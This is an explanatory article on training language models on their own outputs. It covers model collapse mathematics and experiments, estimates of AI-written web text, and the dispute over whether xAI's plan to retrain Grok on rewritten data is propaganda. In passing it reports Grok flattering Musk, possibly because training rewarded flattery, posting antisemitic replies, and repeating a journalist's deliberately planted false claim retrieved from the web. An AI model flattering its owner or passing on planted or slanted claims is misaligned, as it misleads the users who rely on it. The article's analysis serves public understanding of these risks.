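# Training AI systems on their own outputs: reliability, and the charge that it produces propaganda

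## What does it mean to train an AI system on its own outputs?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts well how documents continue. People wrote nearly all the documents used to train early models. Training a model on its own outputs means adding text that a model generated, selected or graded. Researchers call the text that a model generated synthetic data. A generation is one round of producing data with a model and training a model on it. The term "own" is used loosely, since the text often comes from an older model or a competitor's.

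Critics worry that mistakes may accumulate from one generation to the next until the model becomes unreliable. They also worry that each generation may reflect the tastes and opinions of the people who run the training more strongly, until the output amounts to propaganda.

### How a language model learns

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the product of these numbers is the probability of a whole passage:

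p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A language model defines a probability distribution over text. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Canberra" and a little on "Sydney", because some people write that. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token in the training text slightly more probable given the text before it (formally, it lowers the average of −log p over that text). To produce text, the program draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the passage and repeats. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so a claim that appears often in the training text becomes a probable output, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

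Pretraining, the first and largest stage, applies the procedure to a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a news article or a recipe but does not reliably answer questions. The later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. In supervised finetuning, the model trains on example answers, using the same method but far fewer texts. In preference training, the model writes two or more answers to a prompt, a rater records which is better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Some developers do this through a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers as the raters would. Others train directly on pairs of rated answers, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

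The raters are often freelancers. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, pays workers by the hour to label data, draft test prompts and grade outputs for factual accuracy and grammar, according to Nieman Lab. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes job descriptions that involve ensuring the "accuracy, clarity, and natural flow" of chatbot responses. Preference training is already a kind of training on model output, because the raters judge text that the model wrote.

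### How outputs get back into training

An AI system's outputs can become its training data in several ways, which differ in who picks the text and how much reference data accompanies it. Reference data is data from outside this loop that people wrote or instruments recorded.

The least deliberate way for model outputs to enter training data is through the web. People and companies publish machine-written pages, a crawler copies them, and the next pretraining run includes whatever passes the developer's filters. Most of the choices about which outputs to include are therefore made by publishers with no common plan. Much of the data still comes from outside the model, since people write most pages and some of the rest are human drafts that a model revised.

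A developer can also generate text for pretraining by prompting a model to write textbook chapters or exercises, or to restate web pages in cleaner prose. The developer chooses the topics, the generating model and the filter. How much information comes from outside the model depends on the prompt. A model restating a page written by a person passes on that page's facts, perhaps with errors, while a model given only the prompt "write a lesson on photosynthesis" can draw only on its earlier training.

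In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate an older or larger one (the teacher) by training on the teacher's answers or on the probabilities used to generate them. The developer chooses the teacher and the questions. The student gets information that is new to it but mostly not new to the line of models as a whole, because only the questions come from outside. The student can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its skills.

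Choosing which outputs to keep, called curation, changes the effect of training a model on them. For example, a developer may sample sixteen answers to each question and train on only the best one. Users, paid raters, the developer's staff or another model can curate the outputs. In programming and mathematics, developers often use a verifier, which is a check on correctness such as a unit test or a proof checker.

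If a model trains on a random sample of its own answers, the expected first adjustment is zero. The model already gives those answers exactly the probability with which they appear, so only random variation in the sample changes it. Selecting among the answers gives the change a direction, but picking one answer out of sixteen conveys at most four bits of information (log₂ 16), however long the answers are. Those bits may reflect a fact about the world, such as whether a program ran and passed its test, or they may reflect somebody's taste. If another model does the picking, both the answers and the judgment of them come from AI models.

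Finally, some machine text enters the training data passed off as human writing. Companies pay people to write conversations and tests for new models, and several of these workers told New Scientist that they use chatbots to do it; HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("'Inbreeding' in artificial intelligence") retells their accounts. One, under the name Alice, called the practice very widespread and thought that only careless workers get caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another, Bob, broke the rule against this himself before he was promoted to a job catching others. His employer's software took screenshots at random moments, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab.

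Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found similar conduct among OpenAI's contractors through internal documents and interviews. Two contractors told him about people who had lost their work because of it. Mercor, which hires such contractors, replied that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it catches doing so.

We can only guess how common this is. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* describes a study in which researchers at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne had 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, summarise medical research abstracts. The researchers estimated that AI produced 33 to 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. A later study of online survey answers, covered in Retraction Watch's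 *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), found a clear problem only on Mechanical Turk, where chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of responses. Neither study sampled the data that AI companies buy.

When a worker does this, the worker chooses the text, the developer doesn't know about it, and almost no outside information is added. It also makes the developer's records of which data are human unreliable. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham, whom HuffPost Greece quotes from the same report, thinks that even 10% human data is enough to prevent model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety over generations of such training. To rely on a figure like that, a developer has to know which data are human.

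### How much of the web is machine-written?

Estimates of how much web content was AI-generated in 2026 range from a tenth to a half, partly because they count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate. It sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public web archive that developers use for much of their pretraining text. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share was close to zero before 2022 and has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

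The estimated share is higher for pages only in English (32.8%) than for pages with no English (17.0%), and higher on .com domains (29.5%) than on .edu and .gov (about 6%). Sites with few important links pointing to them account for almost four-fifths of the growth. Developers filter and weight what they crawl, so the share in the training text may not match the 24% share of pages.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center report, got a much lower figure from the same archive. Their detector flagged 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. It flagged 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew cautions that these are not a random subset.

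Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) reached the same figure by a different method in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They took monthly samples of newly published English pages from the Internet Archive and classified roughly 35% as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) cites a higher estimate from the firm Graphite Growth, that AI now writes as many online articles as people do. New pages contain more machine text than the web as a whole, which includes many older pages.

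All these numbers depend on detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of machine prose. Detectors sometimes flag human writing and miss machine writing. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms by running their detectors on crawls from before 2022, where almost every flag must be a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages in those crawls. On labelled test texts, it caught about 72% of fully machine-written English and 36% of machine-written text in other languages. They added a second detector for pages with English and corrected the estimate for both kinds of error.

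Pew's researchers also used Open Pangram, but they set their own cut-off, which gave about 1% false alarms, and reported the uncorrected count. That alone does not easily explain the gap between 10% and 32.8%. By a rough calculation, the detector would have had to miss about seven in ten machine-written pages at Pew's cut-off, far more than it missed in the English tests. Part of the gap may come from differences in which pages were included. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, about two-fifths of the archive, and Pew's methodology mentions no such limit.

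Dolezal and colleagues compared four detectors of machine-written text and chose the commercial Pangram v3, which made no errors on texts above 50 words. The test included only 20 machine-written and 20 human texts in each length band, so the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy.

A detector can be accurate enough to estimate averages but too unreliable to classify a single page. When Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and a commercial version, the two agreed in 96% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. The people who check the work of OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use detectors because "they are not reliable," according to the internal document that Cox obtained.

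### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can repeat a false claim from a web page it was never trained on. Many assistants search the web when a user asks a question, copy passages from the results into the model's input, and have the model write an answer from them. This process, called retrieval, does not change the model's parameters.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain recounts testing how easily AI systems pick up false claims. He published an article on his personal website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs, in which he made up a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact. A new training run would take far longer, so the claim almost certainly reached them through search. A Business Insider reporter then tried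 to replace him as champion by publishing her own page, but failed. Germain suspects this was because more pages repeated his version, including his own BBC article, which mentioned the claim to call it false.

Germain wrote his page himself, but an assistant can also copy a machine-written page from search results, such as an entry in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes. Once a false page drops out of the search results, the assistant can no longer copy it, whereas a claim learned in training stays in the model's parameters until the developer changes them. A chatbot citing a false page is therefore poor evidence that training on model outputs has damaged it. However, the chatbot's answer can itself become training data if somebody publishes it and a crawler collects it for the next pretraining run.

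### False statements, loss of variety and slant

People who warn that such training makes models worse may mean that the models lose variety, develop a slant (a systematic lean towards one side), or make false statements. Suppose human writers divide 60 to 40 between two defensible answers to a contested question. A model that always gives the majority's answer has lost variety and has a slant, though neither answer is false. A model that gives the two answers in the proportion 40 to 60 also has a slant, but it has kept as much variety as the human writers (the entropy, a standard measure of spread, is 0.97 bits in both cases). If either model supports its answer with an invented statistic, it has made a false statement. Finding that takes a different kind of check, because somebody has to look the statistic up.

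Dolezal and colleagues found that web pages their detector attributed wholly or partly to AI were, by their measure, 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and scored 107% higher for positive tone. Three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed expected false claims to increase as AI text spreads, but human fact-checkers who looked up claims from the sampled pages found no significant rise in false ones. With only 33 monthly samples and 50 fact-checkers, the study could easily have missed a modest rise.

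The cheerful tone alone does not amount to slant, since a page can be upbeat about everything without favouring either side of a dispute. The charge of propaganda is mainly about slant, which neither a fact-check nor a count of distinct answers will detect. Measuring slant requires a standard for a fair spread of answers, and people disagree about that standard.

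## Why do commenters say that such training produces propaganda?

In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would train its chatbot Grok on text that Grok itself had rewritten. He posted on his social network, X, that a new version would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then "retrain on that". He said that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage", as quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025).

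Musk had been complaining about Grok's answers that week. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025) recounts two of the disputes. When a right-wing account called Catturd wrote that Grok had become "woke fake news" and lied about him, Musk replied, "Shame on you, @Grok." Musk also rejected Grok's comparison of how often right-wing and left-wing political violence occur, calling it a "major fail" and promising to update the program. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that he had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media".

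Musk then asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for the retraining, which he defined as claims that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Griffin (2025) reports in *Elon Musk suggests using Grok 4 to re-write all of human history* that the replies included Holocaust distortion, debunked claims about vaccines and racist pseudoscience about intelligence. Anyone could reply, so the replies are poor evidence of what xAI put into its data, but they do show how differently people understand "factually true".

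### What is right about the garbage complaint

Musk is right that the web is full of spam and mistakes, and that models learn them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is no defender of xAI, complained that the industry trains on "20 trillion tokens of unfiltered sewage" because filtering would cost slightly more. "Unfiltered" is an exaggeration, but many people who dislike Musk's plan also want better filtering.

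The people who write about a subject are also an unrepresentative sample of those with a view on it. *No, Grok, No* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Grok's behaviour, collects several remarks on this. The writer Byrne Hobart pointed out that hardly anyone writes that a person's surname makes no difference to them, so text about surnames comes disproportionately from people with a grudge. He also expected the web to contain more left-leaning arguments, and rather good ones, on issues where opinion moved left during the years when people wrote most of the text. A pseudonymous poster called Roon said that the assistant character in these models fits best with Wikipedia and news articles, which he described as left-liberal.

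If they are right, a model trained on the raw web already has a slant, and leaving the data alone doesn't avoid the problem. That doesn't mean the left-leaning answers are wrong, or that moving them to the right makes them more accurate. Many X users, most of them supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, welcomed the plan anyway, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘Far Too Much Garbage’* (2025).

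### "Straight out of 1984"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, called Musk's plan "straight out of 1984", referring to George Orwell's novel, in which clerks rewrite old newspapers to agree with the Party's current line. Marcus wrote in his newsletter that Musk couldn't get Grok to share his beliefs, so he was going to rewrite history to fit them. Marcus had warned four months earlier that Musk was trying to build a language model that "spouts propaganda in his image".

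A causal argument underlies the Orwell comparison. Marcus observes that most language models give similar and rather bland opinions, which he attributes to developers needing so much text that they all take whatever they can get from the same internet. An owner who wants a model that stands out can finetune it, probably making it less accurate, or change its training data. On this account, reliance on the same web data limits every owner's control over a model's opinions, though nobody designed it to, and rewriting the data removes that limit. Marcus expects Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to try something similar.

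He also doubts that Musk's version would work. There is far too much text to rewrite by hand, automating the job to Musk's satisfaction would be hard, and a model trained on altered data might do worse on standard tests of ability.

Roon, by contrast, wrote that good finetuning data can change a model's politics, starting with thousands of well-judged answers to touchy questions. Giving a model hidden instructions to lean right, he wrote, produces "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". Thousands of answers are very little text next to a pretraining corpus. If Roon is right, the restraint that Marcus describes is weak, because an owner can get a slanted model without changing the pretraining data. A slant in a finished model would then be weak evidence that anyone had rewritten the corpus.

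Bernardino Sassoli de' Bianchi, who teaches logic and the philosophy of science at the University of Milan, objected to the plan whether or not it succeeds. "Rewriting training data to match ideology is wrong on every conceivable level," he wrote in a LinkedIn post that Griffin quotes, and he called the plan "narrative control". Musk would presumably answer that his standard is truth and that he wants to remove ideology. To settle that, somebody would have to check particular corrections against evidence that does not come from Grok.

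### The charge beyond Grok

Other critics think Musk's competitors do the same thing without announcing it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence and worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her, told Axios that "these conversations are already happening" at other companies. She proposed treating powerful models somewhat like public utilities, since she doesn't expect companies to be neutral if asked. The technologist Ben Werdmuller, in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*, wrote that every AI model is a black box whose owners have shaped its supposedly objective answers. He argued that as more people learn about the world from such models, whoever controls their training will control "our prevailing narratives".

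Matthew Kirschenbaum, who holds a chair in artificial intelligence and English at the University of Virginia, makes the most explicit accusation of intent. His *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* (2026) calls Grok "an intentional instrument" for manipulating what people on X take to be true. He also describes a loop in which Grok's replies on X can become training material for later versions. The replies are posts like any others, and users repost them even to mock them. Grokipedia serves both as a reference work for people and as training data.

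Kirschenbaum's opening example doesn't prove intent, however. In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was a better role model than Jesus Christ and would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk said people had tricked Grok into exaggerating, while others suspected that training had rewarded flattery. Kirschenbaum thinks it doesn't matter which is right, because either explanation shows that someone can manipulate the model. But if users tricked Grok, its answers aren't evidence of xAI's aims.

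Some of the worry applies even when nobody intends to produce propaganda. In *AI’s Most Pressing Ethics Problem* (2024), published in the Columbia Journalism Review more than a year before Musk's post, Anika Collier Navaroli, a senior fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, argued that AI models already reproduce the biases in their training data and invent facts, so training new models on their output feeds both faults back in. Without intervention, she expects such a system to "double down on its own biases and inaccuracies". Her examples, such as an image generator that easily produced racist and violent pictures and chatbots that made up court cases, show that the faults exist. Her conclusion also requires the faults to grow from one generation to the next, which the examples don't show. She wants Congress to create an agency that would prohibit the use of synthetic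 data and make companies audit and clean their original data.

Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, make a more modest claim, which is easy to mistake for an accusation of propaganda. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, and Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University, describe three decisions or lapses that changed what AI systems draw on:

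- Reddit's share of the sources that ChatGPT's search cites fell from an average of 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026, and nobody outside OpenAI knows for sure why.
- Grokipedia stopped processing corrections in April 2026 without announcing it, while other AI systems went on citing its pages.
- Google won a bankruptcy auction for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails, which it said would help improve its products and AI models. The sale was not yet final when they wrote.

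Klonick and DiResta complain that routine choices about sources can reshape what the public reads without anyone outside the companies being able to see or contest those choices. They say that none of their examples involved a malign actor. They also don't discuss models that learn from their own outputs. Reddit's disappearance and the citations of Grokipedia concern retrieval, and the Spirit emails are human records.

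DiResta's view of Grokipedia is milder than Kirschenbaum's. In the podcast *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), she called her own entry "two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane" and said that many entries were solid. She was more concerned about how a bad source can gain authority. Grokipedia sometimes cites Infowars, a website known for conspiracy theories, and ChatGPT sometimes cites Grokipedia, so a user may receive an Infowars claim from ChatGPT without seeing where it came from.

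### Does propaganda need intent?

Some of these critics allege an intent to influence people and others don't, and scholars of propaganda disagree about whether intent is required. Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell, in their textbook *Propaganda and Persuasion*, define propaganda as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape people's perceptions, thoughts and behaviour to further the propagandist's aims. This definition requires intent but not lying. A developer who rewrites disputed history to change what readers believe is producing propaganda even if he sincerely believes the new version. Navaroli's feedback loop doesn't qualify, however large the bias becomes, because nobody is trying to influence anyone.

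The philosopher Jason Stanley, in *How Propaganda Works* (2015), puts more weight on what the speech does. One of his central cases is a contribution to public debate that is presented as serving an ideal but tends to erode it. He doesn't require the speaker to be insincere. If a chatbot's maker advertises it as "truth-seeking" but it makes the truth harder to find on contested questions, it seems to fit this description even if the slant was an accident. A drawback of such a broad definition is that it also covers a newspaper whose editors honestly believe they are impartial.

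The evidence needed to call a model's output propaganda depends on the definition used. Tests of a model's answers can reveal a slant, and evidence about readers can show whether it misleads them, but neither can establish what the developer wanted. Establishing that requires instructions to staff, internal messages or a public statement of purpose. Musk's post comes close to such a statement, although the purpose he declares in it is accuracy. His complaints about particular answers are better evidence that he wanted to change Grok's politics, but they don't show whether he saw this as persuading readers or as repairing a faulty product.

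### The argument, claim by claim

Few commenters set out the whole argument, but it can be pieced together from what they wrote. Each step could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers decide what counts as an error or as good text. | Instructions to raters or models that take a side on disputed questions | Instructions that cover only matters outsiders can check |
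| A model rewrites or selects data by that standard. | Edits on disputed topics that mostly follow the developer's known views | Edits that follow independent records, whichever side they favour |
| Retraining removes contrary material. | A new model that cannot fairly explain positions its predecessor could | A new model that still explains them well |
| Repetition strengthens the lean. | A lean that grows over several generations under the same instructions | A lean that appears once and then stays level |
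| The company presents the product as neutral. | Claims of objectivity, with no disclosure of how staff chose the data | A published standard that users know about |

Hardly anyone disputes that developers decide what counts as good text, since they have to decide somehow. The claim about contrary material is harder to assess because Musk didn't say in his post whether xAI would discard the original documents or train on them alongside the rewritten ones. If xAI keeps the originals, the contrary material becomes rarer but doesn't disappear. Even if xAI discards them, a chatbot that searches the web can still find them, provided its developer lets it use those sites.

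Whether repetition strengthens the lean depends on how the editing works. Suppose that 40% of the documents on some question take the minority view. If the editing model converts one in ten of the remaining minority documents in each round, the share falls to 36%, then 32.4%, and so on towards zero. If the model is instead set to bring the share to 30%, the share stops falling once it reaches that level. *Bias Amplification* (2024) cites experiments in which a lean did grow, with classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) increasingly favouring certain labels over generations of training on synthetic data.

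Marcus's accusation against Musk doesn't depend on repetition, since one thorough rewrite followed by one round of training would be enough to produce a slanted model. Navaroli's argument requires repetition but not a developer with an agenda. Evidence about growth over generations therefore matters much more to her argument than to Marcus's.

### How defenders reply

A common reply is that people have already selected what goes into every training set. Axios, in its article criticising Musk, says that no generative AI can be free from bias, because the data overrepresent some people's perspectives and developers make many decisions. Musk therefore had no neutral body of data to corrupt, but this doesn't show that all selection is equally harmful. The web's slant comes from millions of separate writers, whereas a company that rewrites the whole corpus applies one standard to everything in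 it.

The reply also doesn't address the complaint about secrecy. Klonick and DiResta agree that newspapers, libraries and encyclopedias were never neutral, but they argue that readers could at least see the source and identify the institution that made the choice. Users of AI systems often can't do either.

Musk's defenders can also say that correcting an error is not distortion, and they are right when outsiders can check the correction. A model that learns the correct date of a battle is better than one that learned the wrong date. Corrections are harder to check on questions like the one about political violence that annoyed Musk. That question is factual, but the answer depends on which attacks one counts and how one classifies the attackers' motives. An editor who changes the answer without stating a rule for counting has replaced one contestable figure with another.

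"Adding missing information" is more doubtful than "deleting errors". A model can compare documents and detect contradictions between them, but it can't recover an event that no document records. If it fills the gap anyway, the next model will learn the invention as fact.

Navaroli and Musk both think the original data are dirty and want companies to clean them. She would have a public agency require the cleaning and would ban synthetic data, while Musk would have his own model clean the data and then train on the model's output. Replying that correcting errors is harmless therefore does not answer Navaroli, who never denied it, or Sassoli de' Bianchi, who objected to corrections that follow an ideology.

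A more technical reply is that careful selection is how developers keep synthetic data good. *Common misconception*, a post on the discussion site PieFed, calls model collapse "largely a Solved Problem". It points out that the big models all train on synthetic data, and argues that quality matters more than whether a person or a machine wrote the text, since a verifier can throw out the bad examples. This has some force against Navaroli's prediction that things would go wrong "without intervention", because filtering is an intervention, though one has to show in each case that the filter works.

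Selecting outputs for quality is a much weaker answer to the charge of propaganda, because Marcus and Werdmuller object to selection by the developer's idea of quality. A program can reject a bad proof without making a political judgment, but no comparable program exists for judging an essay on immigration. A commenter under the same post added that reinforcement learning (training that rewards answers for scoring well) tends to make models alike. The commenter bet that a model asked for a story would name a character Elara or Elias within five attempts, and such a story may pass every quality check.

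Finally, some people think critics mistake incompetence for a plan. In July 2025, after xAI changed Grok again, Grok posted a run of antisemitic replies on X. Mowshowitz was appalled, but he denied that xAI had turned Grok into a propaganda machine "regardless of context", because its answers could still include the claim that Trump had gutted the National Weather Service and that people had died as a result. He also warned that the screenshots in circulation showed the worst replies users could get after many attempts, and that some prompts contained hidden instructions. When Grok relied on a single partisan source, he could not tell whether someone had steered it there or it had used whatever it found. This is a good reason to doubt claims about intent based on screenshots, though a model that picks its sources badly can still mislead its readers in one direction.

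The AI researcher Andrew Critch was somewhat reassured that all this happened on a public platform, where anyone could search for Grok's replies and examine them. The journalist Heather Bryant, whom Kirschenbaum quotes, took Grok as a sign that other chatbots could be "similarly but less obviously compromised" to suit their owners. Most conversations with those chatbots are private, so outsiders who want to check for a slant have to test the models directly.

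## When does a model trained on its own outputs get worse?

A finite sample of outputs is enough to cause model collapse, in the broad sense of any loss of accuracy or variety over generations, because it always leaves something out. This is true even if nobody selects the outputs and the training procedure has no faults.

### How rare facts disappear

Imagine 1,000 documents that each state a different fact, and a model that reproduces each document with probability 1/1,000. The model writes 1,000 documents as training data for its successor. The probability that a particular fact appears in none of them is

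(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

About 370 of the 1,000 facts therefore vanish in a single generation. Duplicates of other facts take their place, and about a quarter of the facts now appear twice or more. If the successor reproduces documents in the same proportions as its training data, it gives a vanished fact a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

After two generations, about 53% of the facts are lost, and after ten, about 84%. After about 2,000 generations on average, the training set consists entirely of copies of one document.

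This is consistent with the earlier point that training on a random sample of a model's own answers causes no change on average. The expected number of copies of each fact is one in every generation. But a fact that drops to zero copies can't return, so chance can only reduce the number of different facts.

Common facts are much less likely to vanish. A fact in ten of the 1,000 documents has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of vanishing in the first generation. A larger sample also makes a rare fact less likely to vanish, because the risk depends on the expected number of copies in the sample.

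Language models differ from this example because they generalise, so they give some probability to sentences that never appeared in their training data. That helps with grammar or arithmetic, where a model can learn the pattern from other examples, but not with an obscure person's date of birth, which it can't work out that way.

### A bell curve that narrows

The same thing happens with numbers. Suppose the model is a bell curve of people's heights, which has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of spread). Each generation draws 100 heights from the current curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable. Language models learn by the same principle. The new variance is

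s² = (1/100) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of the sample. The sampled heights lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from, so s² is on average only 99/100 of the previous variance. After t generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/100)^t of the original, or about 37% after 100 generations.

A typical run shrinks more than the average, because a few runs that keep wide curves pull the average up. The median variance after 100 generations is only about 13% of its original value. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the average variance at its original value indefinitely. The typical run still falls to about 36% after 100 generations, because random gains and losses multiply. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. Nobody can afford to train many sequences of large models and average them, and *A Probabilistic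 Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that because typical runs differ from the average, researchers should study what happens in a single sequence of models.

The mean also drifts. The first refit typically moves it by about a tenth of a standard deviation, the next sample is centred on the new value, and nothing corrects the shift.

### The 2024 experiment in Nature

The best-known experiment on model collapse was published in Nature in July 2024, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They finetuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then measured its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 34 is equivalent to choosing each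 token from 34 equally likely options. Finetuning on this real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

The researchers then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. These continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model on it, had that model produce another dataset, and continued this way for nine generations. They ran the whole sequence five times.

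Models trained without any of the original text got worse by 20 to 28 points of perplexity, which seems to mean a rise from 34 to between 54 and 62. The decline is clear, but the later models still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125M did before finetuning. Performance got only slightly worse in a variant where every generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data.

The text samples are more striking than the perplexity figures. Given a passage about English church towers, generation 0 wrote about architecture but dated one church to both the 18th century and the late 19th. Generation 1 placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations produced more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability,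 and some that it would almost never have produced.

Several design choices contributed to this result, most importantly throwing away the original text after each generation. The 10% variant suggests how much that mattered, but the comparison isn't clean because the researchers also trained that variant for ten passes over the data instead of five.

They also generated text by beam search, which keeps track of the five most probable partial continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. This removes unusual wording in every generation, much faster than random sampling would. So the experiment technically did select outputs, though by probability rather than anyone's judgment. The worked examples above assume random samples, so they can't explain the full speed of the decline.

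Finally, the model was small and already made many mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues describe two sources of error besides finite samples. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, and training may fail to find the best parameters. A more capable model should make fewer of these errors, but they warn that it may also copy the noise in its data more faithfully. They were confident that larger models trained from scratch would collapse too, but did not test this, citing the carbon emissions.

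The paper recommends that developers preserve access to the original data and keep collecting text not generated by language models, and its critics don't dispute this.

### Replacing the data or adding to them

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that old web pages remain when new ones appear. They compared a training loop in which each generation's data replace the previous data with one in which all the data accumulate.

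Their mathematical model is linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of d inputs to an output containing random noise of variance σ². The first model learns from T real data points. Each model then produces T new outputs, with fresh noise, for the next. When data are replaced, the expected error of the nth model is

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

The fraction is the error of the first model, so the tenth model is ten times as far off. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took this result from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. They then proved that when data accumulate, the error is

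error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

The difference comes from how much each batch's noise moves the fit. Under replacement, the new model fits only the latest batch, so it takes on all of that batch's noise and all the errors of the model that produced it. Under accumulation, the ith batch is only 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise moves the fit only 1/i as far. Because the error is a squared distance, the batch adds 1/i² as much error as it would under replacement.

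A larger training set doesn't explain the whole effect. Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a loop that discards the old data but has the latest model write i times as much in round i, so that the training set is as large as under accumulation. The error then grows with the logarithm of n, slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
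|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

By generation 100, only 1% of the accumulated pool is real, but the error is still bounded, so the synthetic data do limited harm. They don't help this model, because the error never falls below its starting value.

Linear regression also has no rare facts to lose. In the 1,000-document example, accumulation keeps every original document in the pool, so no fact can vanish from the training data, though some become much rarer than others by chance.

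Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" data in this experiment are therefore synthetic. The table shows the loss, which is the average −log p on stories kept out of training, so lower is better.

| Model and number of parameters | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulated | Generation 4, replaced |
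|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2, 9 million, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Temperature controls how strongly the program favours probable tokens when it generates text. At 1.0, which the researchers used except where the table gives another value, the program samples from the model's own distribution. At 0.3 it mostly picks the most likely tokens, somewhat as beam search does. By generation 10, perplexity under replacement had risen from about 6 to 18 at a temperature of 1.0, and to about 19,000 at 0.3. This suggests that beam search accounts for a good part of the deterioration Shumailov and colleagues saw. Temperature made almost no difference when data accumulated.

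The loss fell slightly under accumulation, but probably not because the synthetic stories taught the models anything. The fourth model trained on four times as much text as the first, and so for more steps. In a smaller version of the experiment, with a fifth of the stories, the first model reached a loss of 2.56 after one pass over the data. Adding three synthetic batches lowered the loss to 2.28, while going over the real stories three times lowered it to 1.99.

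Accumulation worked less well for images. When the researchers trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly even though they kept all the data. The generated faces also lost details such as glasses.

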